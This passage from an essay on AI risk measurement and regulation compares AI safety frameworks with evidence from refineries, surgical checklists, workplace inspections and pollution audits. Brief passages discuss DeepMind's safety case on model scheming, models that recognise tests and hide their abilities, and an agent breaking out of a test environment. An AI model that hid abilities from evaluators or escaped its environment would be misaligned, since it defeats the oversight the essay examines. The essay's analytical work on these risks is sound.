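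A list of past near misses also can't include a kind of failure that nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to limit the chance that another test will reveal a new type of failure, which existing fixes would not address. The Good–Turing estimate, an older statistical method, shows why this is possible. If five types of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about 5 in 1,000. This approach requires independent tests that resemble one another, so it can't estimate the chance of a new type of failure in a situation that testers never tried.

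### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a measure that people expect to change before harm occurs. For a factory, this could be the number of overdue equipment checks. An AI developer could track how often people get past its filters or how long staff take to investigate an alert. Unlike catastrophes, these events happen often enough to show a trend, but the trend matters only if it is connected to the harm.

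Banks use AI to detect fraud, but may not learn for weeks or months which payments were fraudulent. In the meantime, they can watch indicators of change in the payments themselves. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested such indicators on about 590,000 real transactions, introducing artificial changes and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The indicators detected every change that affected what the payments looked like, but missed changes in which ones were fraudulent when the payments looked the same as before.

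Fraudsters and people who want to misuse a chatbot have an obvious reason to create changes of this second kind. A filter could go on blocking 99% of the dangerous requests in a company's monthly test while misuse rose because attackers had moved to a method the test didn't include.

### Texas City

Outcome measures can also mislead if they track the wrong harm. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP's injury figures had been improving before the explosion.

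An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined safety at BP's five American refineries. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* reports that the panel concluded BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous chemicals. Carolyn Merritt, the head of the Chemical Safety Board, explained in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* that BP's figures mainly covered slips, falls and vehicle accidents. These accidents dominate the statistics because they are common, but the measures that prevent them, such as handrails and careful driving, don't stop pipes from corroding.

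Other records contained better warnings. ISHN, a safety magazine, reports that consultants working for the panel found overdue equipment tests, dangerously thin pipes that staff had ignored, and a failure to learn from near misses at all five refineries. BP's own audits had also raised concerns. Merritt said in EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* (2007) that executives in London had received them, but that BP's response was "too little and too late". In 2004, the executives challenged the refineries to cut their budgets by another 25%.

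OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had a history of fatal accidents.

The number of overdue equipment tests is an output measure, since it records whether people did the work. At Texas City, it was a better warning of an explosion than the injury rate, which was an outcome measure. BP had chosen a measure connected to falls when it needed one connected to explosions, so the example doesn't show that output measures are generally better. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a decline in harmful advice to ordinary users as evidence that its models were less useful for making biological weapons. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*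 reports that refineries and chemical plants have developed separate indicators of process safety since the explosion.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Another approach is to divide a possible disaster into steps, estimate each one and combine the results. Nuclear engineers have long done this for reactor accidents. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built similar models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers first estimated annual losses with little or no AI, then asked how AI would change each factor.

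Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to make estimates about ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives an example of what such experts have to judge: if a particular coding task is the hardest that a model can reliably solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a certain kind of malware? Each expert gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

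The human experts gave fairly similar estimates of probabilities but disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert, apparently overlooking the starting figure, gave an answer that was a third of the estimate without AI. Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times larger.

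The researchers used simulated experts to model all nine kinds of attack, and one human expert checked the answers. AI increased the expected losses in seven of them. It reduced the expected losses in the other two, partly because the simulated experts had given narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

Multiplying uncertain estimates makes the uncertainty larger. If each of the four estimates is off by a factor of three in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the product could still easily be off by a factor of nine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that numerical scores can appear more precise than they are.

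Still, a number with a stated range is easier to criticise than a phrase such as "acceptably low". Experts who disagree about the total can identify whether the dispute is over the number of attackers or the chance of success, then look for evidence on that. Investigators can also partly check the models against real cyberattacks, which happen every year. They would have far fewer chances to find errors in a model of an engineered pandemic.

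### Arguing that a model is safe

Developers can also make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. They can combine tests, safeguards and expert judgement without reducing them to one number, but a single false premise can invalidate the conclusion.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument runs as follows:

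1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need to be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans, and to understand its own situation.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. The model therefore can't cause severe harm in this way.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on a DeepMind safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises its clarity but finds serious gaps. DeepMind did not define severe harm in the safety case. It also relied on the claim that humans under normal oversight can't cause such harm, which it supported mainly with a short analogy. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it only as research.

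The reviewers also found counterexamples to the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. A misaligned model with access to an important system might likewise need to get only one bad change through.

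The safety case also had no expiry condition. It needed one because it depended on models lacking an understanding of their situation, which developers are trying to improve because it makes models more useful. A separate paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), includes an example safety case with a target of 1 in 10,000. Its list of unresolved doubts includes the fact that nobody had derived the target or assessed how confident to be in it.

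Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, worry that AI developers will produce "paper safety", meaning safety cases written merely to approve decisions already made. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. An AI safety case written just before release comes too late to influence most design decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, see complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers, and suggest that someone should also write the best case that the system is unsafe. A developer could publish both the safety case and the opposing case for every major release.

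### Introducing safeguards at random

Unlike these methods, an experiment can provide a real comparison between people who have a safeguard and people who don't. A company could turn on a new safeguard for a random half of its users and compare the two groups, much as uplift trials randomly give people access to a model. If the company didn't want to withhold the safeguard from anyone permanently, it could introduce it to different groups in a random order over several weeks and compare the groups that have it with those still waiting.

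Measuring prevented harm is practical when the problem is common. By Kaur's calculation, a researcher comparing two models needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, a company testing a safeguard on two groups of conversations would need about 370,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, which is feasible for a popular chatbot. The company could therefore find out whether a safeguard reduces dangerous replies to people who talk about suicide. If enough users consented, it might also learn whether fewer people hurt themselves.

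An experiment can't do the same for catastrophes. There may be no attack in either group, and it would be reckless to turn off a bioweapons filter for half of all users. Attackers could also open several accounts and use whichever had no filter, so the groups would not stay separate. The contractor platforms where Anthropic's filter was off were an accidental experiment of this kind, but users were not randomly assigned to them and there are no known attacks to compare.

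### Are procedures the only usable evidence?

Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies can't wait for good evidence about catastrophic risk. There were no past cases of the most worrying kinds of AI-assisted attack to study, and no statistics on how often they occur. Good answers may come only after dangerous models exist. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to adopt imperfect procedures early, notice what goes wrong and revise them. On this view, it is more useful to ask how often a company improves its framework and whether it resolves its open questions than to complain that the framework lacks rigour.

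This is a good argument for having procedures, but a weaker argument that following them shows a company is safe. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that the five frameworks they examined didn't estimate the total risk, or the risk remaining after safeguards. They think companies should publish such estimates, even if they are guesses, and allow for dangers nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can know how much a safeguard reduces a risk without measuring that risk.

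Procedures can become strong evidence when a long record of results supports them. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. The accidents came from mistakes in the requirements. For example, designers of the Boeing 737 MAX had not properly dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor before two fatal crashes. Airlines have flown enough for engineers to learn which checks work and where they fall short. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophic risks.

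They can still test the procedures without waiting for a disaster. Kaur recommends trying an evaluation on a model that researchers already know has the dangerous ability. Suppose that evaluators get harmful help from 90% of dangerous models and from 10% of acceptable ones. If they then get none from a new model, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of

(1 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 9.

If evaluators get harmful help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, then failing to get it from a new model should lower a 50% estimate that the model is dangerous to 10%. But if they also get harmful help from 85% of acceptable models, the same failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and the estimate should still be 40%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a company reports only that it completed the evaluation, or only its 90% success rate against dangerous models.

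Evaluators who reliably catch a model known to be dangerous could still miss one that recognises tests and hides its abilities. But publishing both rates would give outsiders a reason to trust a procedure beyond the fact that staff carried it out. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable models for comparison but almost never report how often their evaluations catch these models.

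## What do other industries show about requiring procedures and requiring results?

Surgery, factory work and industrial pollution harm people often enough for researchers to count the harm before and after a rule changes. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, so these older fields offer better evidence on whether required procedures make people safer. Such procedures sometimes help. A surgical checklist appeared to halve deaths in eight hospitals, but had no clear effect when hospitals across a Canadian province adopted it.

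### Steps, plans and results

Governments often regulate by telling firms exactly which steps to take. Drawing on the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and others, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two main alternatives. Management-based regulation requires a firm to assess the risks its business creates and plan how to manage them. Performance-based regulation requires a firm to achieve a result and lets it choose the method.

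| Kind of rule | What the firm must do | Older example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Take a specified step | Fit a guard to a saw | Run a specified test before release |
| Management-based | Write a plan for its own risks and follow it | A food company's hygiene plan | A safety framework under California's SB 53 |
| Performance-based | Achieve a specified result | Keep emissions below a limit | Refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, under a Chinese standard |

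Coglianese and David Lazer set out in 2003 when each kind of rule works best. If a government can easily measure results, it should require results. If firms are similar enough for one method to suit them all, it can prescribe that method. Management-based rules work best when firms differ and results are hard to measure. Catastrophic risk from AI is hard to measure, which helps explain why California, New York and Illinois all require frameworks.

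But a plan is useful only if the firm makes it in good faith or someone else can tell when it is bad. Hadfield and Clark give the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It requires a business to set objectives such as fairness, assess its impacts and document its work. The business still decides what fairness means and how to measure it.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend that governments start with broad principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and add detail as they learn. The paper assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That is probably true, but it also assumes that regulators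 have limited expertise, which would make judging those practices difficult too.

### Eight hospitals and a checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Staff go through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether anyone has counted the sponges. Others require discussion among the team, such as having the surgeon describe what might go wrong.

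Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded what happened to 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist, and then followed another 3,955. They compared each hospital with its own earlier record rather than assigning the checklist at random, because staff who moved between operating rooms would have carried the new habits with them.

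The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8% (P = 0.003), and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0% (P < 0.001). The figures for individual hospitals imply about 58 deaths before the checklist and 31 after, so the apparent halving of the death rate is based on fairly few deaths.

The researchers also tracked whether staff took six important safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the operation. Staff completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after. The results for each hospital are less tidy:

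| Hospital | All six steps completed | Major complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% | 1.0% → 0.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% | 1.1% → 0.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% | 0.8% → 1.4% |
| 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% | 1.0% → 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% | 1.4% → 0.0% |
| 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% | 3.6% → 1.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% | 2.1% → 1.7% |
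| 8 | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% | 1.4% → 0.3% |

Hospital 5 improved the most, yet its staff never completed all six steps for any patient, before or after, because they almost never recorded a check of the patient's airway. But the share of patients who were given antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The hospital accounts for more than a third of the overall fall in complications, but an auditor who looked only at full compliance would have seen no change there.

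At hospital 1, staff were already completing all six steps for 94% of patients, and complications still fell by two fifths. The team briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have helped, or staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied. So even in the checklist's most famous success, the rate of completed steps did not reliably show which hospitals became safer.

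### The same idea across Ontario

Starting in July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals claimed to use it for 92% of operations that spring and at least 98% afterwards. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the change to compare operations at 101 hospitals, with 109,341 from a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist and 106,370 from a three-month period after.

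The rate of death in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71% (95% confidence interval 0.66% to 0.76%) to 0.65% (0.60% to 0.70%). These rates are adjusted for differences such as patients' ages and types of operation. The fall was not statistically significant (P = 0.07, or 0.13 with a further adjustment for neighbourhood income). The complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

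The checklist may still have helped. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the observed fall was real and the checklist caused it, about 64 fewer people died among the 106,370 patients, which would easily justify a few minutes of conversation. But the study was large enough to make it very unlikely that deaths halved across Ontario.

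### Why did the results differ?

Hospital staff in Ontario may have ticked the checklist's boxes without doing the checks. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at the Harvard School of Public Health, doubts hospitals' perfect scores. Urbach and colleagues point to a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but staff completed it fully for only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell sharply among patients whose checklist was complete (odds ratio 0.23) but didn't fall among the rest.

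The Dutch figures probably exaggerate the effect of completing the checklist. Staff are more likely to skip a form when a patient is bleeding to death, so the patients without a complete checklist may have been in more danger to begin with. The same problem would affect a comparison between AI developers that complete every procedure and those that don't.

Training is another possible explanation. In the eight-hospital study, a local investigator led the project, the researchers visited each site, and staff heard where their own hospital was falling short. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals used some educational programme or other special effort, but the province required no formal team training. Training doesn't always produce results, though. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients whose surgical teams had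 training and coaching. The death rate was 0.9% before the checklist and 1.0% after. Infections fell by half after colorectal surgery but did not change significantly after the other six types of surgery.

Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. In the four richer hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either (P = 0.18). The two studies therefore conflict less on deaths than they first appear to. They still conflict on complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the richer hospitals, but Ontario's researchers relied on administrative records, which may have missed some improvement.

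The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. People often work better when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of an observer in the operating room did not explain the improvement, but the staff knew about the study even when no observer was there. Urbach and colleagues add that journals are more likely to publish a hospital's success than its failure, and that no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked.

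These explanations call for different responses. If staff were only ticking boxes, Ontario needed better checks. If the original result was inflated, even honest use would have saved fewer lives than people hoped, however well the province enforced it. Ontario's compliance figures could not show which explanation was right, because they would have been close to 100% in both cases.

### Inspectors who turn up unannounced

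California's workplace safety regulator chose some high-hazard workplaces for inspection at random, which gave researchers a much better comparison. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) matched 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival.

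The study covered only 818 workplaces, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger than 9.4%. Inspected firms might also have discouraged workers from reporting injuries, although the larger fall in costs suggests that expensive injuries, which are harder to hide, also became less common. Inspectors usually go where injuries have recently been high, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one even if nobody does anything. Random selection rules out this explanation for the fall in injuries.

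An inspection is a procedure, and the regulator could have reported the number of visits as an output measure. But the inspectors looked at the workplace itself and could order changes and impose fines.

### Auditors with a reason to tell the truth

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill, much as AI developers will under Illinois's SB 315. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, and randomly assigned 233 of them to a different system:

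- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians measured the pollution again at some plants to check the auditors' figures.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is modest compared with how much plants differ from one another.

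This trial gives the best evidence on how to pay AI auditors, a question Brundage and colleagues left open. It shows that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them more honest and change what firms do. It can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. It also measured pollution rather than illness, so we can only infer, though fairly safely, that people's health benefited.

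Gujarat also shows that requiring results isn't automatically better than requiring procedures. The plants there already had numerical limits to meet, but the limits had little effect while the person measuring the pollution depended on the polluter for work.

### What the successful procedures had in common

Where harm fell, people had usually changed something besides their records. At hospital 5, far more patients got antibiotics at the right time, which earlier studies had found cuts wound infections by 33% to 88% on its own. In California and Gujarat, outsiders checked physical conditions at firms, and the firms had reason to expect consequences if the results were bad. In Ontario, by contrast, each hospital reported its own compliance, usually through a nurse on its staff.

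These four studies suggest that a required procedure is more likely to work if separate evidence shows that its steps prevent harm, and if someone without a stake in the answer checks that people carry them out. The studies cannot prove this, because they come from different fields and differ in too many other ways. A checklist might also help by improving teamwork, even if no single item on it matters much.

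None of the four studies directly tests a rule like SB 53, under which firms write their own plans. The checklist gave surgeons specific steps, California's inspectors mostly enforced existing safety rules, and Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against a limit. Hospitals could report near-perfect use of a list that experts had written for them, and a company that writes the list as well as reporting on it has even more room to look compliant.

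### Private regulators for AI

Hadfield and Clark want governments to regulate AI by results but leave much of the technical work to a new industry. Hadfield is an academic who studies law and AI, and Clark works at Anthropic, which their scheme would cover. In what they call a regulatory market:

1. A government decides what results it wants.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those results.
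3. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which.
4. The government checks the results and suspends or removes the licences of regulators that fail.

The private regulators are meant to compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because the government sets the standard they all have to meet. Hadfield and Clark hope the chance to make money would attract engineers and investors to build better tools for controlling AI, a job they think governments are poorly suited to do.

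For self-driving cars, for example, a government could set a maximum accident rate, which everyone involved could check by counting crashes and miles. A private regulator could analyse data from the cars to find dangerous behaviour before it caused a crash. If the cars under one regulator crashed too often, the government could take away that regulator's licence.

Hadfield and Clark suggest licensing companies to test whether they can get a model to give dangerous help with biological weapons. An expert group would decide whether a company's testing "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to the best available attacks. This is an adequacy review, because the experts would judge the quality of the tests and safeguards rather than count attacks or casualties, although Hadfield and Clark describe it as a focus on outcomes. Such a review may be the most anyone can do for so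 rare a harm, and it would still be a great improvement on checking whether a developer had followed its own plan.

The scheme also needs enough companies to support several competing regulators. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this would be difficult if only two or three companies made a particular kind of AI. They say a government might find it easier to oversee five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies. That could well be true of businesses that use AI to screen job applicants, but there is little advantage for the most advanced models, because they come from perhaps a dozen developers that a government could oversee directly.

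Their other main worry is that governments would neglect oversight of the regulators. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash and the American aviation regulator's underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Competing regulators might report each other for cheating, and companies' fees would cover some of the cost. But Hadfield and Clark concede that no design can make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate.

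### Which results does SB 813 name?

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't set a maximum rate of injuries, attacks or other harm, or require anyone else to set one. Supporters of outcome-based rules had hoped for something like a regulatory market.

The law creates a category of approved auditor called an independent verification organisation. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors qualify and how they lose their status. Applicants must show that they can assess an AI system's risks, and they propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. An applicant could therefore choose to measure harm, but the law doesn't require it.

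The audits the law defines cover the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. Each approved organisation must send the state a yearly report on its standards, methods, governance and funding. The report doesn't have to include what the organisation found or whether anyone was hurt.

Earlier drafts were more demanding. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have had private organisations certify AI models under plans that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". The plans had to address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malicious persuasion, and models acting or escaping on their own. Developers of certified models would also have gained a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Even that draft set no acceptable level of harm for any of these dangers. A later version, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy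 and Consumer Protection, included "advanced safety standards" for systems that did substantially better than the legal minimum, but legislators removed these too.

Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit but isn't bound by it. This partly answers Scholl's objection to Fathom's proposal, since a lenient auditor can no longer sell strong protection from lawsuits. But companies also have less reason to pay for an audit.

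A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells such audits to register, starting in 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the company in the previous 12 months. An executive order has since made some of the two laws' deadlines about a year earlier.

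SB 813 may become more important if legislators follow the recommendations the governor published in November, which would make independent verification compulsory. Random Lengths News lists Hadfield among the experts who advised on them. California has a law about who is qualified to check AI companies but has not yet decided what results the companies must achieve.

### How people game a target

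Once a result has consequences, people may find ways to improve the number without reducing the harm. Gujarat's auditors did this by writing down false readings. Other methods are perfectly honest on paper. Suppose that a hospital treats 900 routine patients, of whom 0.5% die, and 100 very sick patients, of whom 5% die. Its overall death rate is

(900 × 0.005 + 100 × 0.05) ÷ 1,000 = 0.95%.

If the hospital turns the very sick patients away, its death rate falls to 0.5%. It then appears nearly twice as safe, although its care has not improved and the sickest patients may now die elsewhere.

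AI companies could do something similar. A company could more easily meet a target for harmful conversations per million by adding millions of trivial conversations, such as automatic requests to summarise emails. It could also ban customers who seem likely to complain, or move a risky product into a separate business.

Hadfield and Clark explain that the Chinese standard in the table above requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. But developers have to assemble their own banks of test questions, with at least 500 of each kind, so a company could choose easy ones. The test would be much harder to game if an outside tester used secret questions.

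Regulators can also adjust results for differences between cases, as Urbach and colleagues did for patients' ages and illnesses, and use results that are hard to relabel. A death, for example, is harder to relabel than a complication. Hospital records of self-harm would be harder for a chatbot company to manipulate than its own classification of conversations, though it would also be harder to show that a chatbot was responsible.

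### Hidden incidents, late penalties and empty pockets

Companies can also avoid penalties by not looking for incidents, a temptation that California's lawsuit against OpenAI has probably strengthened.

The best response is to require companies to look for incidents and to punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. Following the example of Gujarat's repeat measurements, a regulator could search a random sample of a company's logs and compare the incidents it finds with those the company reported. With these checks and penalties, a company would lose more by hiding an incident than by disclosing it.

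A more basic problem with penalising a catastrophe is that the penalty comes afterwards. Supporters of results-based rules can answer that the threat of a penalty works beforehand, but the threat is weaker if executives think a disaster is very unlikely or expect to have left the company by then. Governments could act earlier by penalising less serious events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment. They would need to avoid BP's mistake at Texas City by choosing events that really do lead to disasters.

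In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that checking afterwards no longer manages risk effectively when AI acts without human approval. They also question whether penalties would reach the right people. The developer knows a model's weaknesses, another company adapts it, and a third uses it, so no single company may have both the knowledge and the control needed to prevent harm. They would extend regulation to the whole supply chain. This would help, although companies that share responsibility could blame each other.

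Even a perfectly targeted penalty can't take more money than a company has. Suppose that a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

but the most the company can expect to lose is

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million.

A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth far more to society than it cost, but the company's shareholders would lose money on it. Governments could require insurance, which would make the company pay for some of the risk in advance. But insurers also have limited money, and they would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. The strongest reason to keep some required procedures, even in a system built around results, is that a company that will never be able to pay for the damage has to take precautions before it happens.

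### How AI compares

AI has a lot in common with these industries. Companies know more about their own risks than regulators do, often pay the people who check on them, and can complete the paperwork without changing how they work. But AI lacks several of the things that allowed researchers to find out what worked:

| | Surgery, workplaces and pollution | Common AI harms | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
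| Can researchers count the harm? | Yes | For a few products, such as self-driving cars | No |
| Is there evidence that specific procedures reduce it? | For some | Very little | No |
| Are there enough firms to compare? | Hundreds or more | Many businesses that use AI, but few major developers | About a dozen developers |
| Does the technology stay the same for long enough to learn? | Usually | Often not | No |

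A surgical team can use evidence about antibiotics for decades because bacteria and human bodies change slowly. But if researchers spent two years on an experiment like Gujarat's with an AI safeguard, developers would replace the models several times before it ended. The results might still apply to the auditors, since people's incentives change more slowly than models do.

There are also too few leading developers for a trial with hundreds of companies in each group. But thousands of hospitals, banks and employers use AI, and a state could inspect some of them at random and compare the harm there with the harm at the others, as researchers did with Californian workplaces. For developers, the state could skip the trial and copy Gujarat's reforms by assigning the auditors, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their tests. SB 813 instead allows companies to pay the organisations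 that assess them, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
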